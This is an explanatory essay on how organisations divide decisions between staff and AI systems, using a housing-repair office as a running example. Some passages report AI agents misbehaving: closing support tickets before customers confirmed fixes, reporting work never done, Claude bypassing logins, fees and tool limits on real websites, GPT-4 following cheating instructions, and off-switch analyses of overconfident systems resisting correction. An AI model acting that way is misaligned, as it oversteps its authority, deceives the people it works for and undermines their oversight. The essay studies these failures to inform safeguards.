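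Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, measured how much dividing cases between doctors and an algorithm can reduce errors. Doctors checking photographs of the retina for eye damage caused by diabetes made errors on about 5.5% of them, and an algorithm made errors on 4%. Dividing the photographs between them reduced errors to about 3.5%, which was better than giving them all to the algorithm.

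Some of this gain arose because the algorithm's errors were concentrated in a small set of photographs, which could go to doctors. It made no errors on roughly 40% of the photographs. The rest of the gain came from freeing doctors' time, so that more of them could look at each remaining photograph. Raghu and colleagues also considered planners who count a machine's error as worse than a doctor's. Even a heavy penalty for machine errors would not be a reason to withhold from the algorithm the photographs on which it makes none.

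All this requires predicting which cases the system will get wrong. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) studies a common arrangement in which one AI component answers a question and another scores the answer. If the score is too low, the first component tries again, and an answer that scores high enough goes out without human review. But a high-scoring answer can still be wrong. For example, the scorer may accept a figure from the wrong year's accounts.

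Cho and Sun therefore have human experts mark a sample of the answers the system would have released. An organisation that tolerates a 5% error rate can then calculate how likely it would be to see so few mistakes if the true rate were 5%. For a single passing score, 59 correct answers in a row would be fairly strong evidence that the error rate is below 5%, because a system with a 5% error rate would produce such a run less than 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). Cho and Sun need stronger evidence because they compare many combinations of passing scores and limits on the number of attempts. They choose the approved combination that releases the most answers.

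On questions about financial reports, the share of answers that could be released without review rose from 2.50% to 24.17% as the experts marked more answers. About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. Simpler methods that relied on consistently high scores either exceeded the 5% limit or released at most 1.30% of answers. The experts still had to handle three-quarters of the questions, but the organisation had evidence to support answering the rest without them.

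The best division of decisions between people and AI changes as systems improve. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) ran an experiment in which people judged whether statements were true. The best policy was to let the AI decide when it was confident and to give people the rest. Showing people the AI's predictions for those remaining statements added almost nothing. The AI was GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. In an August 2026 version of the paper, they recalculated the result for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. The best policy still gave people a substantial, though much smaller, share of the statements, but it was barely more accurate than letting the AI decide them all.

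Staff also need time for the cases they receive. Two people in the housing office can decide 2,000 requests a month, so after the 500 safety requests they have time for 1,500 that the system passes on. Any more would form a queue, and each request a person reviewed would then delay another tenant's as well as costing €4. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* accordingly varies the cost of deferring with the experts' workload.

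Passing on the whole case can also waste information. In an example from *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025), a machine predicts from a patient's vital signs, while a clinician predicts from the history the patient gives aloud. Whichever of them decides, the other's information goes unused. It may be better for the clinician to give the history to the machine. Similarly, housing staff could ring a tenant, ask whether water is still coming through the ceiling, and enter the answer for the system to use.

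### The most accurate system may be the wrong one

Sometimes the person chooses which cases to hand over to a system, as when a shopper decides whether to let an AI agent buy something. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best system is then not necessarily the one that is most accurate on its own.

In their model, the person and the machine each have information about only part of the situation. Their worked example has 16 equally likely situations. In each, the correct action is a number, which can stand for the most a shopper should pay for an item, in euros. The shopper knows only her own needs, and the agent has information only about the state of the market.

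| | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need A | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Need B | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| Need C | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Need D | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

To make the agent as accurate as possible on its own, a designer would have it offer the average of each column: 14, 12, 40 and 10. Greenwood and colleagues measure error as the squared difference from the correct number, which averages 202 for this agent. But the shopper knows that the right price for need C is always 40, so she would never use the agent for it. If the designer leaves need C out of the averages, the agent offers 5.33, 2.67, 40 and 0. Its own error rises to 268, because these prices are badly wrong for need C. But since the shopper handles need C herself, the error of the two together falls from 54.5 to 5.3.

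The system with the best overall test score may therefore be the wrong choice, and a buyer would do better to test each system on the cases they expect to give it. But if the shopper mistakenly gives the specialised agent a purchase with need C, its average error is 1,049, compared with 590 for the general agent. A housing system designed only for routine repairs might likewise do especially badly with a burst pipe mistaken for a small leak.

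The model assumes the shopper knows when the agent does better than she does. Even if she does, a company may prefer an agent that people use as often as possible, and Greenwood and colleagues prove that such an agent can be far worse for its users than the best one. Designers who only want to help users have no known method that efficiently finds the best agent in every case. They can watch which cases people hand over, retrain the agent on those and repeat. In simulations this often produced a good agent, though not always the best.

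### Decisions people want to keep

People may want to make a decision themselves even if a machine would make it well. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults how much of a task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. Each person considered one task from each of nine areas, such as travel, creative work and health. Of the 2,601 answers, 15.0% were "the entire amount" and 16.0% were "none".

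The answers varied a good deal by area. For mental health and emotional support, 31.8% wanted the AI to do none of the task and 10.0% wanted it to do everything. For travel, the figures were 10.4% and 21.1%. Opinion on personal finance was split, with 18.7% choosing none and 17.0% everything. All the participants had used AI before and most had a positive attitude to it, so the general public might want to do more of these tasks themselves.

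People who worried that automation would make life less exciting or fulfilling wanted less of it. Trust in the AI was much more strongly associated with how much automation people wanted. The question assumed that the AI could do the whole task, but some people probably still doubted that it would do it well. Those who answered "none" may therefore include people who would accept some automation if they trusted the system, as well as people who would always want to do the task themselves.

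Some people were willing to hand over the work but not the final decision. One wanted an AI to find suitable appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Only 8.8% of the written answers explicitly asked for this control, though the question was an open one about how the AI should do the task. Keeping the final decision protects people only if they notice what is wrong with a proposal, and reviewers often miss errors.

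Moor's example of medical diagnosis shows why such wishes can't settle every case. Wanting to plan one's own holiday may be reason enough to do it, because much less is at stake. But Wheeler and colleagues asked people about tasks in their own lives, and organisations often delegate decisions that affect other people. The housing staff may be glad to stop choosing repair dates while tenants would rather have a person choose them, and the office won't know unless it asks the tenants.

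## State the objective and the limits of authority

Once the housing office has chosen which requests to hand over, it has to tell the system what it wants. Even a competent system can then pursue something else. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) paraphrases a Reddit post about a company that measured its AI agent on how quickly it resolved customer support tickets. According to the post, the agent began marking tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed that their problems were fixed.

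### How an objective gets lost

The company wanted to solve customers' problems, but it measured speed as a proxy measure, a measurable quantity that stands in for the objective. Speed may have been a good proxy while people did the work, if they closed a ticket only after fixing the problem. Suppose staff closed 80 of every 100 tickets within a day and fixed the problem in 76 of them, while the agent closes 98 but fixes only 60. The company's figures would improve even though it was helping fewer customers. Social media feeds that maximise clicks have a similar weakness.

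The instruction probably also had a gap, because nobody had told the agent who decides whether a problem is solved. A new employee would probably have known, or asked. If the company meant customers to decide, the agent exceeded its authority when it closed their tickets, even though the software didn't prevent it.

The company could measure confirmed fixes instead of speed, tell the agent that only a customer can confirm a fix, or remove its ability to close tickets. A new measure alone might not be enough, since an agent measured on confirmations could pester customers until they click "yes". *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes reward misspecification, in which designers give a system an imperfect or incomplete objective, from reward hacking, in which the system exploits the resulting loopholes in the measure to score well without doing what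 the designers intended.

### What users complain about

Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts, written between January 2025 and June 2026, from eight Reddit communities that discuss AI agents. They looked for cases in which an agent carried out a task in a way its user did not expect or want, and excluded cases in which it lacked the ability to do the task. A language model found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts and sorted them into 23 categories, which the researchers had arranged in seven groups.

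| Group | Share of failures | Most common category in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Poor use of time and resources | 29.0% | Running on without progress (15.4%) |
| Not following instructions or plans | 26.8% | Ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%) |
| False accounts | 17.3% | Reporting actions it never took (10.3%) |
| Misjudging its authority | 15.7% | Acting outside the task (7.5%) |
| Poor social conduct | 6.8% | Sounding more certain than it should (3.6%) |
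| Exposing information | 2.5% | (single category) |
| Passing the check but missing the point | 1.9% | (single category) |

The support agent belongs in the last row. Over the 18 months, the share of failures involving not following instructions or plans fell from 31% to 21%, while the share involving poor use of time and resources rose. Mittal and colleagues suggest that agents became better at following instructions, so people gave them longer tasks, which offer more opportunities to waste time.

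The table can't show how often agents fail. People post more readily about something infuriating than about a task that went well, and they can't complain about a failure they haven't noticed. Most of the communities were also about programming or running language models, so their posts are weak evidence about agents that book repairs.

A survey of 73 experienced users shows that a category's share of the failures on Reddit is a misleading measure of its frequency. Each user read about five of the 23 categories and reported whether they had experienced them. Agents that deferred to the user despite contrary evidence accounted for only 1.4% of the failures on Reddit, but 15 of the 17 people asked about them had encountered one. Across all the categories, the Reddit and survey rankings were almost unrelated.

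The same users rated how severe each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. They tended to rate more severe failures as harder to notice (the correlation was −0.61, where −1 would mean the rankings were exact opposites). They rated getting round security controls most severe, at 4.24 out of 5, and gave only 1.83 to an agent's mistakes about which tools it had. Other failures they considered both severe and hard to notice included taking consequential actions without asking and reporting work the agent hadn't done.

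These ratings are partly guesses, since nearly half came from people who had never experienced the failure they were rating. People who had experienced a failure rated it less severe and easier to notice. Experience may have taught them how to handle it, or they may have known only about the noticeable cases. Either way, a delegator who waits for complaints will probably hear mostly about delays and ignored instructions.

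Asking people what has gone wrong isn't enough either. Before seeing any examples, only 36 of the 73 users described a specific failure, and together they mentioned 14 of the 23 categories. After they read examples, each category was recognised by at least one user. An office that wants to know how its system fails should therefore show staff a list of example failures.

### Tasks that succeed but overstep

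Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an AI agent that can read and write files and send messages, for five everyday tasks. In one, the agent drafted and sent an email to a professor. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students on average rated its success at 3.70, their trust in it at 3.10, and their wish that it would ask before acting at 4.65. All 20 brought up that it had sent the email without letting them check it first.

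Pochampally and colleagues call this *delegation regret*. The user regrets that the agent acted beyond what they would have authorised, even if it did the work well. The task was to draft and send the email, so the agent had not disobeyed, but some students only discovered the limit they wanted when the agent crossed it. One student had told it to send the email once it was written, but still expected a pause, because "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context".

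In another task, the agent checked which version of an assignment was ready to submit. A mistake could have hurt a student's grade, but trust averaged 3.80 and the wish to be asked only 2.40. Students could check the answer before acting on it, but they couldn't take back an email someone else had received. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that this combination of irreversibility and visibility to others matters more than the stakes alone.

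The experiment can't establish that, because the two tasks differed in other ways and everyone did them in the same order. The email task also had the lowest success rating of the five, so some of the dissatisfaction may have been with what the email said. The students were reacting to one agent that sent emails without a preview. An approval prompt would have addressed their main complaint, provided they read what they approved.

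An agent can also ignore limits set by third parties. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how Claude, the company's AI model, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Claude also bypassed restrictions to get data that required an access token or a fee, and evaded limits on one of its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies, which Anthropic notified. The company judged the real-world impact minimal.

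A fee or a login means the owner hasn't given everyone permission to see the data. A person who asks an agent to find some figures may not mention such barriers, because they don't expect the agent to meet one. The agent can then treat the barrier as part of the problem to solve. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, a measure that does not depend on better instructions.

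### When a vague goal suits the delegator

People sometimes benefit from leaving an objective vague. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked people to report ten die rolls and paid them one cent for each point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents, while someone who reported a six every time earned 60.

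When people reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. Others had a simple program report for them, and how many were honest depended on how they instructed it:

- With explicit rules, they specified which number the program should report for each possible roll. About 75% were honest.
- With example data, they chose one of three sets of past reports for the program to learn from. About 50% chose the honest set.
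- With a general goal, they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". Only about 15% chose accuracy.

In a second experiment, people who chose to delegate the reports behaved almost identically. The comparison between methods is a little unfair to the people with the dial, because moving it even one notch from accuracy counted as cheating. But the main results also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of counting honest people.

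Köbis and colleagues explain that a general goal lets people profit from cheating without telling the machine to cheat. They compare this to a ride-hailing algorithm, set to maximise profit, that urged drivers to relocate in order to create a shortage and raise prices. A manager who tells a system to "reduce welfare overpayments" or "improve closing times" could benefit in the same way without asking for anything improper. Writing down how the system may pursue the goal makes that harder, though a quarter of the people who wrote explicit rules still cheated.

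The researchers also tested whether agents would follow dishonest instructions given in ordinary language. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that when told to cheat fully on the die rolls, human agents complied 42% of the time and the language model GPT-4 complied 93% of the time. In a second task, where cheating meant not declaring income for tax, humans complied 26% of the time and GPT-4 complied 61% of the time. The human agents were paid to follow instructions, so those who refused gave up money.

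The models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. But an organisation whose staff sometimes refuse improper instructions shouldn't assume that a system will do the same. The wording of a prohibition also mattered. For three of the four models, a general reminder about fairness and integrity did not stop most of the cheating on die rolls. Forbidding misreporting of die rolls "under any circumstances", at the end of the user's instructions, worked best.

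### When a system has reason to ask

No set of instructions covers every case, so a system will sometimes be unsure what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when such a system has reason to let a person decide. In the paper's model, the system can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person allow or stop it. It aims only to do what is best for the person, but it doesn't know exactly what that is.

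Suppose the housing system could repair one tenant's heating tomorrow by cancelling another tenant's visit. It estimates a 60% chance that this is what the office would want, in which case it is worth 10. Otherwise it is worth −20. Acting without asking has an expected value of

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.

Switching off is worth 0. A person who never errs would allow the swap when it is worth 10 and stop it otherwise, so deferring to that person is worth

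0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The system therefore does best to ask. Now suppose it is 95% sure that the office would want the swap. Acting is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5, and asking a person who never errs is worth 9.5. But real people sometimes stop good actions and allow bad ones. If they do so in a share *e* of cases of each kind, asking is worth

9.5 × (1 − *e*) − 1 × *e* = 9.5 − 10.5*e*.

This is more than 8.5 only if *e* is below 1 / 10.5, or about 9.5%.

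| | 60% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | −2 | 8.5 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |
| Ask a person who never errs | 6 | 9.5 |
| Ask a person who errs in 10% of cases | 4.6 | 8.45 |

The less certain system would still benefit from asking someone who was wrong up to 43% of the time (6 / 14). A completely certain system would gain nothing from asking someone who was never wrong, and would do worse by asking anyone who was sometimes wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

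"The Off-Switch Game" proves that a system does at least as well by deferring to a person who never errs as by acting or switching itself off, and does strictly better if it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Deferring helps because the person's decision carries information about what they want. If the person pressed the switch at random, the decision would carry no such information, and the system would have no reason to keep the switch working.

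A system has more reason to accept correction if it treats its stated objective as incomplete evidence of what people want. If the housing system treated "minimise average waiting time" as a complete statement of what people want, it would treat any human decision that lengthened the average as a mistake. But too much doubt makes a system less useful. Suppose it should be 95% confident in a swap but is only 60% confident. When nobody is available to ask, it switches off and earns 0 instead of 8.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident system is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective.

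Overconfidence is more dangerous. If the system is 95% sure when it should be 60% sure, and people err in 10% of cases, it acts without asking. It estimates an average value of 8.5, but the actual average is −2. Asking would have averaged 4.6. *The Veto Variable* (2026) credits Carey with a general version of this objection: a system with wrong beliefs about people's values or rationality can still resist correction, even though its designers built it to be uncertain.

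Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise another problem with their own model, in which the person is the only source of information about the objective. If the system could get that information elsewhere, it might do better to disable the switch, learn it there, and then decide for itself.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a system may have reason not to ask even a perfectly rational person, if each has information the other lacks. Suppose only the housing system has information on whether a fault is serious, and only the manager knows whether the building is due for demolition. If the building will stay, either repair is worth 10. If it is due for demolition, repairing a serious fault is worth 3 and repairing a minor one is worth −20. If the system always asks and both kinds of fault are equally likely, a manager who knows the building is due for demolition will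 stop the repair, because its average value is −8.5. The system does better to repair serious faults without asking and ask only about minor ones. In this example, telling the manager how serious the fault is would be enough to solve the problem, so a request for a decision should include the information the system has.

Communication also takes resources, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) examines how this changes the best strategy. A larger difficulty is that all these results concern an ideal system whose goal is to serve the person and which calculates expected values correctly. They explain why such a system would accept correction, but not how to build one. An organisation that buys a system can't assume it works this way, so it has to specify when the system must ask.

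### A written mandate

The housing office could put its instructions in a short document with four parts.

| Part | What the housing office might write |
|---|---|
| Aim | Choose visit dates so that no reported fault injures anyone and no tenant waits unreasonably long for other repairs. Safety comes first. Average waiting time is a rough guide to progress and not the aim. |
| Forbidden actions | Do not close a request, cancel a visit that a tenant has accepted, or reclassify a safety request as routine. Do not work round a login, a fee, a refusal or a technical limit. Do not pass work to another system unless the same limits bind it. |
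| Points of escalation | Pass the request to the duty officer if the description suggests danger, the tenant has already had two delays, instructions conflict, or a limit blocks the work. Include the tenant's own words and anything else relevant. If nobody replies within an hour, call the emergency line. |
| Evidence of completion | A repair is complete when the contractor has reported it and the tenant has confirmed that it worked. Staff check both in records that the system cannot edit. |

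Under these terms, the system could not swap the two tenants' visits on its own, however high its confidence in the swap. It would have to ask the tenant whose visit it proposed to move, or pass the case to the duty officer.

The experiments with die rolls favour naming specific forbidden actions, but the office can only name those it has thought of. It can reduce the risk by reversing the rule for actions that are hard to undo and affect someone outside the office, so that the system may take only those the mandate expressly allows. Where possible, the office should also withhold the technical permission to take any others, because a system without access to the "close" button can't close a request, however it interprets its instructions.

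The rules for escalation have to match the number of requests staff have time to review, which in this office is 1,500 a month besides the safety cases. Before the system starts, the office can test its proposed rules on last month's requests. If the system would have escalated 1,900 of them under those rules, the office needs narrower rules or more staff.

Some evidence of completion must come from outside the system, because users often complain of agents that report work they haven't done. Mittal and colleagues describe an agent that reported updating 15 files when it had updated only 14. Someone who glanced at a few of them would probably have believed it. Many tenants won't reply when the office asks whether a repair worked, and if the office counts their silence as confirmation, it will repeat the support company's mistake. It could instead record those repairs as unconfirmed and telephone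 a random sample of the tenants.

Tomašev and colleagues define delegation more broadly than this mandate does: it also transfers responsibility and accountability, and requires a way for the parties to establish trust. They would vary the limits with the task. Sending an external email needs stricter controls than drafting one because a sent email can't be undone. Work that is hard to verify needs either a system the delegator has good reason to trust or expensive oversight. The housing office could apply this by giving the system more freedom to propose dates than to cancel them.

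Tomašev and colleagues also warn against relying on a system that carries out any instruction that breaks no explicit rule. They borrow the term *zone of indifference* from research on organisations, where it means the range of orders that people follow without thinking critically. A wide zone is especially risky when one system passes work to another. The office might ask for a visit before Friday unless the tenant objects, and its system might then ask a contractor's system for a visit before Friday. Each system would have followed an acceptable instruction, but the tenant's right to object would have been lost. Tomašev and colleagues want systems to challenge such requests or ask a person when the context is ambiguous. That would catch some of the cases a mandate doesn't foresee, but staff would have more questions to answer.

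The company that trains a system also influences how it interprets a mandate. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, calls for models that understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. The new version ordinarily treats instructions as the clearest signal of what people value. Much as in the off-switch game, an instruction is then strong evidence about the objective but not a complete statement of it.

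According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries and trains models to respect them, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. The housing office's mandate would therefore operate inside limits that the office didn't write and can't remove. The mandate also covers details that a general document can't, such as which repairs are urgent and who the duty officer is.

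A model that infers intentions could fill some of the gaps in a mandate. It might recognise that a "small leak" that has soaked two rooms is an emergency. But it might also wrongly infer that the office would welcome a cancelled visit, so the mandate should make clear that forbidden actions are not open to interpretation. OpenAI says that its current models do not yet fully meet its new Model Spec, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). An office therefore has to test how a model behaves rather than rely on the published Spec.

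In the commentary *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that in many of the Spec's new examples several considerations support the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The housing office could make the same mistake. An example about water pouring through a ceiling adds little to its mandate, because any reading of the aim would give the same answer. The office would learn more by asking its staff whether the last visit this week should go to a tenant who has reported damp three times or to one who has just lost hot water. If the staff disagree, the office hasn't yet decided what it wants the system to do.

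## Choose what the person still does

The mandate lists the cases in which the housing system must pass a request to a person. It does not specify what staff do about the other requests. They could approve each date, look over the day's schedule, check a sample of the dates a week later, or do nothing. These options differ in how much staff time they take and which mistakes they let through.

### Ten levels and four stages

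In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers who studied the remote control of undersea vehicles, ranked ten ways for a person and a computer to share a decision. Applied to choosing a visit date for a dripping tap, their levels look roughly like this:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; a member of staff picks the date |
| 2 | Lists all the possible dates |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
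| 4 | Suggests one date |
| 5 | Books that date if a member of staff approves |
| 6 | Books it unless someone objects within a set time |
| 7 | Books it, then informs staff |
| 8 | Books it, and informs staff only if they ask |
| 9 | Books it, and informs staff only if it judges that they need to know |
| 10 | Books it without involving staff at all |

At level 5 staff are in the loop, and at levels 6 and 7 they are on the loop if they look. The step from 5 to 6 matters most in an ordinary working week because it changes what happens when nobody acts. If the only person scheduled to work is off sick, a booking waits at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

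The ten levels describe how people and computers share a choice, but a task also includes work before and after the choice. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided a task into four stages, each of which a designer can automate a little or a lot.

| Stage | Staff do it | The system does it |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Read the tenant's form and look up earlier requests | Collects the form, photographs, earlier requests and crews' calendars |
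| Analysing it | Judge how urgent the fault is and how long the repair will take | Estimates both |
| Choosing an action | Pick a date | Picks a date |
| Carrying it out | Book the crew and write to the tenant | Books the crew and sends the message |

The office could automate every stage except the third, so that staff use a well-prepared file to choose each date and never have to type a letter.

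Researchers combine levels and stages into a degree of automation, which rises when a system does more of a stage or takes on a later one. This measure can't rank every pair of systems. For example, if one system estimates urgency very thoroughly but leaves the dates to staff, and another sorts requests by age and books the dates itself, neither is clearly more automated.

### Bainbridge's ironies

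The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) why the person who remains to handle rare failures is in a poor position to do so. Her examples came mostly from industrial plants and flight decks.

Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" describes a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators keep whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate. Usually that means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

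Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. The designer can add an alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. A deeper problem is that operators often can't check an automatic system's decisions by making the same ones in parallel, because the organisation installed the system to decide better or faster than they can. At best, they can judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

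An operator who takes over from an automated system needs an up-to-date picture of the process. People who ran a plant by hand built up that picture as they worked, and Bainbridge noted that some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has only been watching knows less about the state of the process and may be out of practice. Operators also take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than running the plant normally did. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

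On June 1, 2009, Air France Flight 447 was cruising over the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The captain had gone to rest a few minutes earlier. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

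The French investigators reported in 2012 that the airspeed readings had been wrong for less than a minute. The co-pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed, and the crew never identified the stall. The stall warning made this harder because it stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers treated it as invalid. Lowering the nose, the correct response, made the speed valid again and restarted the warning.

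The crew had to take over suddenly, in an abnormal situation and without relevant practice, which are the conditions Bainbridge described. But other crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar circumstances and flown on safely, so the handover alone doesn't explain the crash.

### Whether more automation makes failures worse

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a general version of Bainbridge's worry in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, where DOA stands for "degree of automation". The lumberjack effect is that more automation improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works, but makes performance worse when it fails. The name comes from the idea that taller trees fall farther.

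The evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis that three of the four researchers published with another colleague. It covered 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, the team ranked the degrees of automation and the results, then calculated how well the two rankings matched. A correlation of 1 means results always improved as automation increased, −1 means they always got worse, and 0 means there was no pattern.

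| Measure | Average rank correlation | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 0.51 | 16 |
| Performance after a return to manual work | −0.34 | 9 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 | 11 |

These averages show the direction of an effect and how consistent it was, but not its size. A housing manager can't use them to estimate how many more bad dates staff would choose on the day the system broke down.

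The trade-off looked sharper in six experiments that compared automation that only analysed information with automation that also selected an action. The correlation was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for the return to manual work, plausibly because people who choose the action themselves stay more aware of what is going on. In the housing office, estimating how urgent a repair is would count as analysis, and picking its date would count as selecting an action. But at most three of the six experiments measured a return to manual work, so the −0.90 is based on very little data.

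Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that students took part in all but four of the 18 experiments. They present those four alongside their own experiment with licensed operators in a full nuclear plant simulator. More automation improved routine performance in one of the five, worsened it in another and made no difference in three. The nuclear operators' awareness of the situation improved with more automation, the opposite of the prediction.

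Jamieson and Skraaning tested for the trade-off directly in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), again with expert operators in a full simulator, and found none. Wickens and colleagues replied that it was not a proper test because of weaknesses in the simulation, the measures and the results. Jamieson and Skraaning kept their sceptical conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020).

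The objection about students seems right, but it leaves open the most important question, whether experienced staff will cope with a breakdown. Of the five experiments in the comparison with non-students, only one, with air traffic controllers, has a figure for performance after a return to manual work, and that figure is 0. One figure is too little evidence to assure an organisation that its experienced staff will cope.

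Jamieson and Skraaning also report that several airlines wrote policies around fixed levels of automation and later dropped them. Pilots switch the parts of an autoflight system on and off in combinations that don't form a single scale. The levels and stages are still convenient for describing who does what, and the housing office can use them that way.

A newer experiment suggests that the office should also ask which part of the automation might fail. In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people a simulated air traffic control task. One aid highlighted aircraft on course for a conflict or near-conflict and left people to separate them. A more automated aid resolved the conflicts itself. The automation failed once for each participant. The comparison group had only the aid that resolved conflicts,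 so that was the aid that failed for them.

| Aids provided | What failed | Share who missed the failure, against the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Resolving only | 8 percentage points lower |
| Both | Both | 15 points higher |
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 points higher |

People with both aids also noticed a failure of the resolving aid 23.6 seconds sooner, as long as the highlighting still worked. When the highlighting failed too, having it led more people to miss the resolving aid's failure. Bowden and colleagues suggest that participants relied too much on the highlighting to direct their attention. In the housing office, highlighting urgent requests would probably help staff spot a bad date for one of them. But staff might not open the request in which a tenant had described a burst pipe as a small leak.

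### Five designs and what they miss

Organisations that use AI agents mostly choose among five arrangements, alone or combined. The two remaining housing staff work 40 days a month between them. Safety requests take ten of those days, which leaves 30 for the 9,500 routine requests. One person can decide 50 requests a day from scratch. Suppose checking a proposed date takes a quarter as long, so one person can check 200 a day.

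| Design | Staff days a month | When the tenant gets a date | Failure it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | 47.5 | When someone has checked it | A pattern across many dates, such as one estate always coming last |
| Approve a plan (an hour a day on the whole schedule) | 2.5 | Once a day | Changes after approval, as when a crew falls ill |
| Veto within two hours | Up to 47.5 | After two hours | Anything nobody looks at in time |
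| Escalate exceptions (1,000 requests) | 20 | At once, except for those requests | Mistakes the system makes confidently |
| Sample later (5%, decided afresh) | 9.5 | At once | Rare mistakes, and common ones until after the harm |

The staff don't have time to approve every date. Letting them veto dates instead would save time only to the extent that they skip some checks, so the office would have to decide which ones. Otherwise, the staff will skip whichever checks they run out of time for.

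*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much the other gaps matter. The researchers had an AI model read the full records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents and note where each error began. Most of the runs were attempts at benchmark questions, so the figures are only a rough guide to office work.

In 37 of the 95 runs, the error began while the agents were setting the scope of the task or choosing what to do. A person approving the plan could have caught at most those 37, because the other 58 errors began later. The median error began 18% of the way through the run, and the median delay before an error showed was about two-thirds of the run. A short veto period would often have ended before the error showed, so in those cases the reviewer could have caught it only by seeing it in the action itself.

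Escalation would have had a different weakness, since agents are unlikely to ask for help because of evidence they overlook. In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Wang and colleagues found that an independent judge who read the unused evidence could have caught many of the errors. The housing office could similarly have a second system compare each date with the tenant's own words and pass any mismatch to staff.

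Approving each of an agent's actions gives a person the chance to stop mistakes, but the mistakes can be hard to spot among routine actions. In one run, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some software. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Of its 98 actions, only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent. A person who had to approve all 98 might have approved both without noticing anything wrong, while a person who had to approve only outside changes would have seen just those two odd requests.

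Gomes and McPeak, writing for the coding-agent company Cursor, also argue that people stop reading approval prompts carefully after seeing enough of them. Their answer is an automatic review that varies how freely the agent may act. The next section covers testing how well people perform as approvers.

Checking a sample of decisions afterward costs little and measures common errors well. If the system chooses a bad date for 4% of requests, a sample of 475 will contain about 19 of these errors. But sampling is poor at finding rare errors. Thirteen hidden emergencies a month were enough to cancel the savings from automation, and a 5% sample has only a 49% chance of including even one of them (1 − 0.95¹³).

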